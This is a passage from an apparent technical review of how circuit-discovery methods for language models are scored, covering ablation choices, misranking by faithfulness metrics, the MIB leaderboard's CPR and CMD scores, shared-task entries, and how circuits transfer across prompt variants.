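The ranking of the scores themselves also depends on the type of ablation. On edited circuits, KL divergence misranks least under resample ablation and most under zero ablation. The pooled figures also combine opposite results from individual tasks. For edited circuits under zero ablation, the logit difference misranks 79% of IOI pairs and KL divergence misranks 20%, but on Greater-Than the rates are 25% for the logit difference and 53% for KL divergence.

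Part of the disagreement probably comes from circuits that overshoot the model. KL divergence penalizes overshooting, while the other two scores, as the study defines them, reward it.

Requiring all three scores to agree can still select the worse circuit. Across the three ablations, the worse circuit did better on all three scores in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons of search results from pretrained models. The loss was at least 5 points in 144 of these.

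### Restoring the model's own activations

The paper's explanation for misranking is context distortion. Ablating everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the nodes inside it, so those nodes no longer compute what they do in the full model. This may disrupt one circuit more than another, and the score may then rank the less disrupted circuit higher.

To test this, the researchers selected 100 misranked pairs of circuits, half from pretrained models and half from InterpBench. The circuits in each pair differed in $Q$ by at least 0.5 points, and KL divergence misranked them on both the validation and the test prompts. The researchers then restored the full model's activations on some of the ablated edges and checked whether KL divergence now ranked the circuit with the higher original $Q$ above the other. For each pair, they tried ten random sets of edges at each of five sizes, found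 the sets that corrected the ranking on the validation prompts, and tested those on the test prompts.

This reversed the wrong preference in 96 of the 100 pairs. It worked even at the smallest size in 60 pairs. At that size, the median successful set restored the inputs to one node, on 17 edges.

The result is good evidence that the ranking depends on what the circuit receives from outside. It is weaker evidence that distortion caused the original mistake, because each pair had up to 50 chances to reverse. If each random restoration had an independent 6% chance of reversing the order, at least one of 50 would do so about 95% of the time. The tries weren't independent, and using separate test prompts ruled out reversals that only worked on the validation prompts. But a restoration that favors one circuit by chance will probably do so on both sets of prompts. The study had no matched random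 controls, such as applying the same procedure to correctly ranked pairs and counting how often it makes them wrong.

Restoration can also add information that the circuit couldn't have computed itself, so the researchers treat it as a diagnostic and don't propose it as a new score.

### Is agreement the right yardstick?

$Q$ uses resample ablation, so it is not independent of the scores it is used to evaluate. The rise from 4.4% to 53.4% on Greater-Than therefore shows that zero ablation and resample ablation order the same circuits very differently, but not which order is right. If $Q$ used zero ablation, the resample scores might have the high misranking rates instead.

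When $F$ also uses resample ablation, context distortion affects both sides of the comparison. The prompts and the output measure still differ, and the measure alone can cause a misranking. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.55 and "John" 0.45. Circuit B gives "Mary" 0.95, and circuit W gives "Mary" 0.45. B has the same top answer as the model and W doesn't, but W's KL divergence is only 0.02, against 0.69 for B. KL divergence ranks W higher, which is reasonable because W is much closer to the model's actual uncertainty.

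Many of the losses under resample ablation are also small. The median was 1.0 point for edited circuits in pretrained models and 0.67 points for search results. With 100 test prompts and three replacements for each, one point is three answers out of 300, which could all come from one prompt. The misranking rates count losses of any size, so a different sample of prompts would probably reverse some of these pairs. If only losses of at least 5 points are counted, KL divergence under resample ablation misranked 36 of 5,316 pairs of search results from pretrained models, or 0.7%, instead of 18%. The same threshold gives 9.5% under zero ablation, so those misrankings are much harder to attribute to noise.

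The researchers defend $Q$ by noting that it generally falls as they replace more of the reference circuit. On IOI it drops from 99% for the original circuit to 48% when they replace three quarters of the edges. The planted circuits also score between 97% and 100%, which is less surprising because the InterpBench models were trained to behave correctly under resampling. On Docstring the reference circuit scores only 34%, so $Q$ there mostly compares circuits that don't reproduce the model's answers.

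A high $Q$ doesn't identify the planted mechanism either. On all ten InterpBench tasks, EAP-IG's circuits had an average $Q$ at least as high as the planted circuit's. The researchers accept that a circuit can match the model's answers without recovering its mechanism. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives another reason for caution, reporting that on IOI, ACDC returned substantially different circuits at the same threshold when it visited the edges in a different order. None of the ten InterpBench models is among the 16 on which Gupta and colleagues measured overlap, so the two sets of results don't show whether EAP-IG's high-$Q$ circuits also contain the right edges.

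## Public leaderboards for circuit discovery

Public leaderboards cover more methods, models and tasks than any single experiment, but nobody controls what differs between two entries. The entries may score edges with different formulas, select them by different rules, or use different amounts of data and tuning. A leaderboard can therefore show that the ranking of methods changes from one score to another, but it usually can't show why.

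The main leaderboard for circuit discovery belongs to MIB, the benchmark that Mueller and colleagues released in 2025. (MIB also has a separate track for methods that look for variables, such as the carried 1 in addition.)

### How MIB scores a method

The four tasks in MIB's circuit track are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, MCQA and ARC. MCQA consists of multiple-choice questions whose answer is in the prompt ("A box is brown. What color is a box?"), and ARC consists of grade-school science questions, split into an easy set and a challenge set. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). MIB uses a model on a task only if its accuracy is at least 75%, which leaves twelve model-task combinations, counting addition and subtraction separately.

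Every prompt has a fixed corrupted partner with a different right answer. The test replaces everything outside the circuit with activations from the partner, then measures the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the partner's answer. The fully ablated model therefore gives the partner's answer the higher logit, and a circuit with a faithfulness of 0 does the same. If the full model's logit difference is 4 and the ablated model's is −4, a circuit that gives both answers equal logits scores 0.5.

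Entrants upload circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model, or a list of importance scores from which MIB builds the circuits. Including a node counts as including all its outgoing edges. With $C_k$ as the circuit that keeps a fraction $k$ of the model, the two scores are

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(C_k)\rvert\,dk$$

CPR is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. In practice, both are sums computed from ten points joined by straight lines, one for each of the nine circuits and one for the full model. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* gives the formulas.

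Those points are at circuit sizes of 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the model. Because the area uses a linear scale, the three largest sizes carry 85% of the weight and the four smallest carry 1.4% between them. The score therefore depends mostly on circuits larger than 10% of the model, the sizes that Conmy and colleagues thought mattered little.

The full model always has a faithfulness of 1 and a weight of 0.25. A method that recovers nothing at any smaller size therefore gets a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75. A random ordering of edges gets roughly the same scores.

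### Two scores, two sets of circuits

MIB computes CPR and CMD on different circuits, ranking edges by their signed scores for CPR and by their absolute scores for CMD (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*). An edge with a negative score lowers the model's preference for the right answer, so including it should lower CPR. For CMD, the circuit has to match the model, including the parts that work against the right answer, such as IOI's negative name movers.

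We can check from the scores alone whether a published pair of numbers could come from one set of circuits. The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, so for any one faithfulness curve

$$\mathrm{CMD} \;\ge\; \lvert 1 - \mathrm{CPR}\rvert$$

On IOI with Qwen-2.5, EAP has a CPR of 0.26, so its CMD on the same circuits would be at least 0.74 (apart from a negligible 0.001, because the sums start at 0.1%). Its published CMD is 0.15, so the two scores must describe different circuits.

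If faithfulness never exceeds 1 and both scores use the same circuits, the inequality becomes an equality, and CPR and CMD always rank methods in the same order. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026), which introduces another search method, comes close to this case. It reports a CMD of 0.03 and a CPR of 0.97 for EAP-IG on IOI in one model. These values sum to 1, so reporting both adds nothing. The two scores can therefore disagree only when faithfulness exceeds 1 or when they use circuits with different edges, and both occur on MIB's leaderboard.

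### Where the order changes

The table gives some of the reversals. EAP-IG-inputs is the version of EAP-IG described earlier, and EAP-IG-activations interpolates between activations instead of embeddings. NAP-IG scores nodes instead of edges. The methods used the paired prompts in their searches, except in the row marked otherwise. Most of the numbers are from Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. NAP-IG's CMD and the random ordering's CPR are from Mueller and colleagues.

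| Task and model | Leads on CPR | Leads on CMD | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCQA, Llama-3.1 | NAP-IG | EAP | 1.87 vs. 1.00 | 0.33 vs. 0.09 |
| MCQA, Qwen-2.5 | EAP-IG-inputs | EAP-IG-activations | 1.16 vs. 0.77 | 0.08 vs. 0.05 |
| ARC (challenge), Llama-3.1 | EAP-IG-inputs | EAP | 0.98 vs. 0.82 | 0.22 vs. 0.18 |
| IOI, Gemma-2 | EAP-IG-inputs | EAP-IG-activations | 3.20 vs. 2.07 | 0.04 vs. 0.03 |
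| IOI, Qwen-2.5 | EAP with mean ablation | EAP | 0.71 vs. 0.26 | 0.18 vs. 0.15 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Random ordering | EAP | 0.28 vs. 0.26 | 0.72 vs. 0.15 |

NAP-IG has the best CPR of any method listed for MCQA with Llama-3.1, but its CMD is more than three times EAP's. The MCQA test set has only 50 questions, and the tables include no confidence intervals, so the smaller gaps on that task could be due to chance.

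In the last row, EAP does no better than random ordering on CPR, where random's lead of 0.02 is not meaningful, but far better on the other score. This may be because EAP gave some crucial edges large scores with the wrong sign. Such an edge goes to the bottom of a list sorted by signed score but near the top of a list sorted by magnitude.

Three edge methods that use the paired prompts (EAP and the two versions of EAP-IG) have both CPR and CMD scores in all eleven columns of the tables, where addition and subtraction share a column. Comparing each pair of these methods in every column gives 33 comparisons. Twelve are ties to two decimals on at least one score. In seven of the other 21, the method that wins on CPR loses on CMD.

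Even with the same score, the best method depends on the task and the model. Among MIB's own baselines in the tables, EAP-IG-inputs has the best CPR for most task-model pairs. But NAP-IG is best on MCQA with Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, EAP-IG-activations on the easy ARC questions with Gemma-2, and exact edge patching on IOI with GPT-2. On IOI with Llama-3.1, NAP-IG's CPR is only 0.42, against 2.08 for EAP-IG-inputs, so someone who tested only MCQA on that model would pick a method that does badly on IOI.

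### Searching with the ablation used in the test

A few entries differ in only one respect, so comparing them is closer to a controlled comparison. MIB lists EAP with three kinds of replacement value: activations from the paired prompt, mean activations, and the learned constants of optimal ablation. Paired-prompt activations score better than mean activations on CMD in all eleven columns and on CPR in nine.

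One would expect this result even if paired prompts had no general advantage, because with them EAP estimates the effect of the replacement used in the test, while with means it estimates the effect of a different one. MIB has no column that tests circuits with mean ablation, so it can't show whether paired prompts produce better circuits or just circuits better suited to this test.

MIB includes one check that doesn't depend on faithfulness. Mueller and colleagues added an InterpBench model, which has a planted circuit, because it is unclear what the lower and upper bounds of faithfulness are. Here the order of the three ablations flips:

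| EAP with | AUROC, InterpBench | CMD, IOI in GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Means | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Learned constants | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| Paired prompts | 0.73 | 0.03 |

The two columns come from different models, so the difference in ranking could mean either that faithfulness rewards the wrong circuits or that mean ablation works better on the InterpBench model. Measuring CMD on the InterpBench model would settle which explanation is right. The AUROC gaps are also small for a single model. A random ordering scored 0.44 there instead of the expected 0.5, a larger deviation than the 0.05 gap between mean ablation and paired prompts.

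### From columns to one overall order

The way a leaderboard combines its columns into a single order can decide which method ranks higher. EAP-IG-activations has a better CMD than EAP in five of the eleven columns, a worse one in three, and ties in the rest, so it ranks higher by number of wins. But its three losses, all on multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1, are large enough that EAP has the better average CMD (0.075 against 0.095, where lower is better).

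Averages of CPR have another problem, because CPR has no upper limit. EAP-IG-inputs scores 3.20 on IOI with Gemma-2 and 0.98 on the ARC challenge set, so columns like the first dominate a plain average. One remedy is to pass every score through a sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, before averaging. The sigmoid is nearly flat for large $x$, so very high scores gain little. With two invented methods:

| | CPR on task 1 | CPR on task 2 | Average | Average after sigmoid |
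|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 5.0 | 0.8 | 2.90 | 0.84 |
| Method B | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.10 | 0.89 |

A leads on the plain average, but B overtakes it after scaling. The sigmoid makes much less difference for CMD because nearly all competitive values lie between 0 and 0.4, where the curve is almost straight.

Missing entries make this worse. Several methods are too slow for the larger models and have results only for GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5, so their averages cover different columns and aren't comparable with the other methods' averages.

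### The 2025 shared task

In 2025 the BlackboxNLP workshop ran a competition on MIB. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track, and Arad and colleagues reported the results on a hidden test set.

Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined existing methods. Their parallel ensemble averages each edge's scores from EAP and both versions of EAP-IG. The sequential ensemble uses EAP-IG-inputs scores as the starting point for Edge Pruning, the mask-learning method, which then refines them. The hybrid averages all four sets of scores. Nikankin and colleagues kept the EAP-IG scores and changed how edges are selected. Each cell gives CPR, then CMD:

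| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | MCQA, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs | 1.85, 0.03 | 1.63, 0.02 | 1.16, 0.08 |
| Parallel ensemble | 2.11, 0.02 | 1.88, 0.02 | 0.79, 0.07 |
| Sequential ensemble | 2.37, 0.03 | 1.71, 0.02 | 1.16, 0.07 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43, 0.03 | 1.88, 0.02 | 1.19, 0.04 |
| Nikankin and colleagues | 1.89, 0.02 | 1.71, 0.01 | 1.04, 0.08 |

The hybrid has the best CPR in every column, though it ties for first in one. On IOI, Nikankin and colleagues beat the hybrid on CMD by 0.01, but the scores are rounded, so this is weak evidence for a reversal. The third team's method, which scores whole paths from input to output, did well on IOI in GPT-2 (CPR 2.24, CMD 0.02) and badly on the same task in Qwen-2.5 (CPR 0.35, CMD 0.57).

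The work by Nikankin and colleagues is the more informative for this topic, because they tested each change separately. There are three:

- **Filtering unstable edges.** They recomputed the edge scores on 10 bootstrap samples of the training data and dropped edges whose confidence interval wasn't clearly on one side of a threshold. In two settings they examined, 9.1% and 6.5% of edges changed sign between samples.
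- **The positive-negative ratio.** For a circuit of $k$ edges, they first take a fixed share of $k$ from the edges with the highest positive scores, then fill the rest by magnitude. This limits how many negative edges get in.
- **Integer programming.** MIB's usual greedy procedure builds a circuit backward from the output, one edge at a time. They instead solved for the connected circuit with the highest total score.

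The spread of a score across bootstrap samples already estimates the score's standard error, but the filter's formula also divides that spread by $\sqrt{10}$. The resulting interval is about a third as wide as an ordinary 95% interval, so the filter keeps some edges whose sign is quite uncertain.

On the validation data, filtering alone raised CPR in all six combinations of task and model. It made CMD worse in four of them, raising it from 0.025 to 0.285 on IOI with Qwen-2.5. The team therefore used the filter for CPR and the positive-negative ratio for CMD, each with integer programming. This is sensible if the goal is to do well on both scores, but it means the team's entry contains two different methods.

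The gains on the public test set were small. For each score, the chosen combination beat the greedy baseline in four of six cases. The four improvements in CMD were at most 0.003, and the average CMD got slightly worse, from 0.075 to 0.077, mainly because of IOI with Gemma-2. The largest improvement in CPR was from 2.27 to 2.51, on IOI with Qwen-2.5.

Integer programming was much better than the greedy procedure at maximizing the total edge score, but it hardly improved faithfulness. Nikankin and colleagues take this as a sign that EAP-IG's scores differ from the edges' real importance. Redundant edges would produce the same result, because single-edge scores misjudge them.

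### The leaderboard in late 2026

By September 2026 a new method had taken first place by a wide margin. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, report an average score of 5.6 on the hidden test set for their method, MAttr, and 1.95 for the runner-up. (These must be plain averages of CPR, since no average of sigmoid-scaled scores can exceed 1.)

MAttr learns one importance score per component. At each training step it picks a circuit size uniformly at random, keeps roughly that many of the highest-scoring components, replaces the rest with activations from the paired prompt, and adjusts the scores to raise the logit difference. CPR uses the same replacement and averages a rescaled logit difference over all sizes with equal weight. Apart from some smoothing during training, MAttr therefore optimizes almost exactly what CPR measures.

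The full model contributes 0.25 to a CPR of 5.6, so the smaller circuits must overshoot heavily, with a weighted average faithfulness of about 7. By the inequality above, their average CMD would be at least 4.6, compared with about 0.7 for a random ordering. MAttr is far ahead of everything else on CPR, but its circuits would match the model less closely than random ones.

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) compares its own method, JuntaLearner, with the MAttr team's released node-level circuits on MIB's public test set. MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly from overshoot, but JuntaLearner did better on CMD. The sum of 1 − CMD over the twelve combinations was 9.1 for JuntaLearner and 1.0 for MAttr, which means average CMDs of 0.24 and 0.92. This is a real reversal, and the gap on CMD is far too large to be noise, although the team was testing its own method and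 used one training seed per combination.

The two methods also train in opposite ways, and each tends to do well on the test that resembles its training. MAttr ablates everything outside the candidate circuit, as a faithfulness test does, while JuntaLearner ablates the candidate circuit and searches for the largest drop in performance. Across fifteen other combinations of task and model, MAttr did better than JuntaLearner's default version on a summary of faithfulness in eight, but removing JuntaLearner's circuit did more damage in twelve.

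Arora and colleagues criticize CPR because very high faithfulness at some circuit sizes can make up for low faithfulness at others, and because large circuits dominate the score. They propose compactness, which replaces the logit difference with the share of prompts where the original answer has a higher logit than the partner prompt's answer. Compactness also averages over circuit size on a logarithmic scale, so circuits with 0.1% to 1% of the model get a third of the weight instead of 1%.

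This changes some rankings. Two older mask-learning methods, when trained for a single circuit size, had high CPRs but were less compact than a simple gradient method that works like EAP. MAttr had the highest CPR for every kind of component tested, from whole heads to single neurons, but integrated gradients was slightly more compact for some kinds. When small sizes were drawn more often in training, MAttr became more compact than integrated gradients, but its CPR fell somewhat.

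Vaidyanathan and colleagues also use a logarithmic scale, and cap faithfulness at 1 so that overshoot doesn't raise the score. They use two curves from a verb-agreement task to show how this can change which circuit ranking scores better. The first ranking recovers the behavior from the smallest sizes on, while the second recovers nothing below about 1% of the model and later overshoots. The second does better on CPR, by 1.01 to 0.94, and very slightly better on CMD. The first does better on the capped logarithmic score, by 0.76 to 0.59. On MIB, though, this score still put MAttr ahead of JuntaLearner on faithfulness, because MAttr's curve rises earlier. So MAttr's lead on CPR doesn't come only from overshoot and large circuits.

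Papers that use MIB don't always report both of its scores. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tests RelP in place of integrated gradients and reports CMD for Llama-3.1, while Arora and colleagues report CPR and compactness. Readers can't tell from either paper how its method would rank on the omitted score.

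## Experiments that vary the prompts and the task

Unlike leaderboards, some studies keep the search method and the score fixed and change only the corrupted prompts, the wording, the sample of prompts or the task. Their results help readers judge whether a ranking of methods would hold on other prompts.

### Why the corrupted prompt is part of the question

A researcher can corrupt the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" by replacing the second "John" with a random name, such as "Charlie", or with "Mary". Using "Charlie" leaves no repeated name, so the test finds components that respond to the repetition itself. Using "Mary" keeps a repeated name but changes the right answer to "John", so the test finds only components that respond to which name is repeated.

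The two corruptions can rank the same components differently. Suppose heads A and B each add 2 to the logit of any name that appears only once, and head C adds 3 to the logit of the first name in the sentence whenever a name appears twice. The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is then 7 on the original prompt.

| Second "John" becomes | Logit difference on the corrupted prompt | Drop from replacing A (or B) | Drop from replacing C |
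|---|---|---|---|
| "Charlie" | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| "Mary" | −1 | 4 | 0 |

Head C is the most important head with the random name but has no effect with the swap, and both results are correct. Because the result depends on the corrupted prompt, IOI scores from MIB, where the corrupted prompt has a different right answer, aren't comparable with scores from a study that uses random names.

Corrupting prompts with random noise raises the same issue. Méloux and colleagues added Gaussian noise to GPT-2 small's token embeddings at nine strengths and found that the selected edges depended on the strength. They say that changing the strength changes the experimental question.

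### Inputs on which published circuits fail

*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) reports a more demanding test of the published IOI, Docstring and Greater-Than circuits. For each circuit, it draws 1,000 original prompts and 1,000 corrupted ones and tests all one million pairs. The two prompts in the usual IOI pairs differ only in the names, but here they could also differ in the place and the object. The table gives the KL divergence between the model and the circuit.

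| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The ranking is the same in every column, even for the worst cases. The IOI circuit does badly even on average. If the model were certain of its answer, a divergence of 5.15 would mean that the circuit gave that answer a probability of 0.6%.

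Seven of the ten worst Docstring pairs had the same corrupted prompt, a function with a parameter called "file". On these pairs, the circuit tended to predict "file", although the original prompt didn't contain it. This shows that components outside the circuit can affect the answer, but part of the damage is spoofing, where the ablated components introduce false information.

The worst IOI pairs often involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that some components outside the circuit become active only in such contexts. The ten worst pairs are weak evidence for this on their own, because the dataset has only eight objects. If two are romantic, 44% of random pairs have a romantic object in at least one prompt. The Greater-Than failures have a simpler explanation. They occur when the original year is late in the century and the corrupted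 one is early, so the two prompts allow very different sets of answers. Even then, the circuit's top answer matched the model's in all ten worst cases.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also calculate how many samples a claim about rare failures needs. Their method sorts the sampled divergences and takes one at a rank slightly above the percentile of interest. This value is too low only if unusually many samples fall below the true percentile, and the binomial distribution gives the probability of that. With 1,049 independent samples, the 99.5th percentile of the sample is at least as high as the true 99th percentile with 95% probability. A similar bound on the 99.9th percentile, at 99.9% probability, takes 31,236 samples. Their million pairs reuse the same prompts, so they conservatively count them as 1,000 samples. By comparison, a circuit that passes on all of 50 random prompts could still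 fail on nearly 6% of prompts (at 95% confidence).

### Circuits found on one kind of prompt and tested on another

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tests whether a circuit for one version of a task works on another. The researchers wrote 32 versions of four tasks, with 600 prompts for finding each circuit and 200 for testing it. The seven IOI versions vary the word order, use the passive voice, add a third person or a filler sentence, or replace the names with letters ("Person X"). Each circuit contains 5% of the model's edges. In the corrupted IOI prompts, a random name replaces the second name.

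To judge whether a drop in faithfulness is real, the researchers estimated a noise floor for each version. They drew two bootstrap samples of the version's test prompts, measured the same circuit's faithfulness on both, and repeated this 2,000 times. The floor is the 95th percentile of the differences between the two scores, and the median floor was 0.056. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it scored lower on the test version than the circuit found on that version, by more than the larger of the two versions' floors.

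Of 136 pairs of versions across three models, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction and 7 in neither. Transfer between the name and letter versions of IOI failed in both directions in all three models. The table gives the faithfulness of the EAP-IG circuits.

| Model | Tested on | Circuit from names | Circuit from letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | names | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| | letters | 0.56 | 0.83 |
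| Llama-3.1 | names | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| | letters | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Qwen-2.5 (7 billion) | names | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| | letters | 0.76 | 0.84 |

The order of the two circuits reverses in every model, and all six gaps exceed the noise floor. The same reversal appears in GPT-2 small with E-Act, which ablates each edge instead of estimating the effect from gradients.

Results for word order are less symmetrical. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on prompts that mention the answer first scores only 0.52 on prompts that mention it second, while the circuit found on those prompts scores 0.85. The answer-second circuit scores 0.55 on answer-first prompts, close to the 0.59 of the answer-first circuit. The two-person circuit also scores lower than the three-person circuit on the more complex three-person prompts (0.42 against 0.56). GPT-2 small answers only 61% of these prompts correctly, so the lower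 score may partly come from the difficulty of the task.

Some differences between circuits reflect how well the search worked on each set of prompts, so a low score on other prompts doesn't always mean that the model computes the answer differently there. The circuit found on prompts that mention the answer second scores 0.89 on prompts with a filler sentence, while the circuit found on the filler prompts scores 0.56. If the search always found the best circuit of a given size, the circuit found on the filler prompts would score at least as high on them as the other circuit.

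### Does the order of the methods change?

On IOI in GPT-2 small the order of the three methods never changes. Each circuit here was tested on the version it came from.

| IOI version | E-Act | EAP-IG | EAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer mentioned first | 0.87 | 0.59 | −0.12 |
| Answer mentioned second | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| Both orders mixed | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| Passive | 1.02 | 0.52 | −0.52 |
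| Filler sentence | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Three people | 1.06 | 0.56 | −0.85 |
| Letters | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.40 |

EAP-IG also beats EAP on all seven versions in both larger models, so it wins all 21 of their comparisons on IOI. E-Act would have been too slow to run on the larger models.

The ranking of the methods does change on other tasks. In sequence completion, the model continues a repeated list of names, and in longer versions it has to look further back to identify the pattern. In entity binding, it has to recall which object is in which box.

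| Task | Model | Version | EAP-IG | EAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence completion | GPT-2 small | 2-gram | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| | GPT-2 small | 4-gram | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| | Llama-3.1 | 2-gram | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Entity binding | Llama-3.1 | two boxes, comma between | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| | Llama-3.1 | two boxes, period between | 0.70 | 0.78 |

The noise floors for sequence completion were at most 0.055 in GPT-2 small and 0.047 in Llama-3.1. On 2-gram prompts, EAP-IG's lead in GPT-2 small and EAP's lead in Llama-3.1 are both clearly larger than these floors. The reversal within GPT-2 small is borderline, because EAP's lead on 4-gram prompts is only about 0.06. Replacing a comma with a period also swaps the two methods' ranks, but EAP's lead of 0.08 is smaller than the floors reported for that task in Llama-3.1 (0.09 to 0.13), so it isn't good evidence of a reversal.

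These floors include only the variation from the choice of test prompts for a fixed EAP-IG circuit, not the variation from repeating the search on new prompts. Even the clearer reversal therefore needs repeated searches to confirm it.

### Different computations or sampling noise

Sampling noise should shrink as the number of prompts grows, but a difference between computations should persist. Méloux and colleagues measured how much each edge's effect varies between prompts in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation was often about half the mean with real ablations, and often larger than the mean with EAP's estimates. Averaging over 100 prompts divides the standard deviation by 10, so the error is still about 5% of the mean for real ablations and 10% or more for EAP. Edges close to the selection threshold can therefore enter or leave a circuit by chance.

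*Data-driven Circuit Discovery* measures how much circuits differ by chance. Circuits found on separate halves of the same version's prompts had an edge overlap of 0.58. The median overlap was 0.54, barely below this baseline, for pairs of versions that transferred both ways, and 0.45 for pairs that transferred neither way. For names and letters in GPT-2 small, the overlap was 0.30. Low overlap alone doesn't establish a different computation, since the circuits for tokens of different frequency also overlapped little but were interchangeable. It is better evidence when transfer also fails in both directions.

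High faithfulness doesn't show that there is only one computation either. When the researchers searched for a circuit in Llama-3.1 using an equal mix of arithmetic and entity-binding prompts, the circuit they found scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on entity binding. The arithmetic circuit scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on arithmetic. The researchers propose grouping prompts by their edge scores before searching. This separated the versions in all seven pairs that transferred in neither direction, but for the other pairs it wasn't consistently better than random grouping.

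*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* distinguishes three kinds of variation in EAP-IG and explains each differently. The first is resampling variance, which the paper reduces with a new method called CEAP. EAP-IG multiplies an activation's total change by the average gradient. CEAP multiplies the change in each step by the gradient in that step:

$$\text{EAP-IG: } \frac{a^K - a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k \qquad\qquad \text{CEAP: } \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k\,(a^{k+1} - a^k)$$

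Here $a^k$ is the activation and $g^k$ the gradient at step $k$ of the $K$ steps between the corrupted and original prompts. Suppose an activation changes by 1/3, 1 and 1/3 over three steps, with gradients of 1, 0 and 1. Its real effect is 2/3. CEAP scores it at 2/3, but EAP-IG scores it at 10/9. A second activation with a real effect of 1 and a constant gradient scores 1 under both methods, so EAP-IG wrongly ranks the first activation above the second.

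The researchers drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a set of about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits. CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did, but they weren't consistently more faithful. The ranking therefore didn't reverse, since CEAP did better on stability and roughly tied on faithfulness. One likely reason for the tie is that ablating the edges outside the circuit moves the activations off the path along which both methods compute their scores.

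The second kind, rephrasing variance, seems to reflect real differences in how the model handles each template. On verb agreement, the circuits found for individual prompts in GPT-2 small split the templates into two groups with almost no overlap between them. In one case the full model gave the correct verb form a probability 0.12 higher than the wrong form, but with a circuit found on a prompt from another template, it gave the wrong form a probability 0.22 higher. Training models with sparse weights didn't solve the problem. The paper concludes that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because a task can have countless templates. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, since different-looking circuits may still be interchangeable and the paper's failed transfer is only one example.

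The third kind is the variation in faithfulness between prompts, which remains even if each prompt gets its own circuit. The paper considers it mostly harmless. When the model's preference is weak, the most important edges contribute much less than usual, while minor edges contribute nearly as much as usual. Suppose a circuit's edges contribute 9 on one prompt and the remaining edges contribute 1, while on another prompt they contribute 1 and 0.8. The circuit recovers 90% of the total on the first prompt and 56% on the second, although the amount it misses falls from 1 to 0.8.

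### How stable a circuit should be

Méloux and colleagues compared bootstrap samples with new datasets from the same generator and with paraphrased prompts. For IOI, the table gives the average edge overlap between EAP-IG circuits and, in parentheses, the share of prompts where the circuit's answer differed from the model's.

| Model | Bootstrap samples | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
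| GPT-2 small | 0.67 (11%) | 0.88 (3%) | 0.89 (1%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 (66%) | 0.86 (15%) | 0.88 (16%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 (69%) | 0.76 (22%) | 0.74 (18%) |

They suggest that the mechanism is somewhat more robust to changes in wording than to sampling noise. But bootstrap samples should vary about as much as new datasets of the same size, so the large gap between the first two columns, in both errors and overlap, suggests that the datasets or settings also differed in some other way.

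They also varied the version of EAP, the way scores are combined across prompts, and the ablation. On IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG-activations had an overlap of only 0.04 with the median circuit across settings, yet its error rate was 10%, compared with 11% for the standard version. This gap doesn't show which version is better, because the standard version's error rate had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across bootstrap samples.

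Méloux and colleagues ask researchers to report the average overlap and the relative variation in error over at least 100 bootstrap samples, to test other settings, and to vary the strength of the corruption. They tentatively suggest a minimum overlap of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable, which none of the IOI circuits in the bootstrap column reaches. A circuit can also pass too easily, as on verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the overlap was 1.00 but the circuit had only one edge.

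### How many prompts, runs and tasks a comparison needs

A paired bootstrap compares two methods on the same prompts and keeps each prompt's two results together. In this invented example, two circuits answer the same 400 prompts, 200 from each of two templates, and the score is the share of answers that match the full model's.

| Template | Both match | Only A | Only B | Neither | A's lead | 95% interval |
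|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 136 | 14 | 4 | 46 | +0.05 | 0.01 to 0.09 |
| 2 | 125 | 5 | 17 | 53 | −0.06 | −0.10 to −0.02 |

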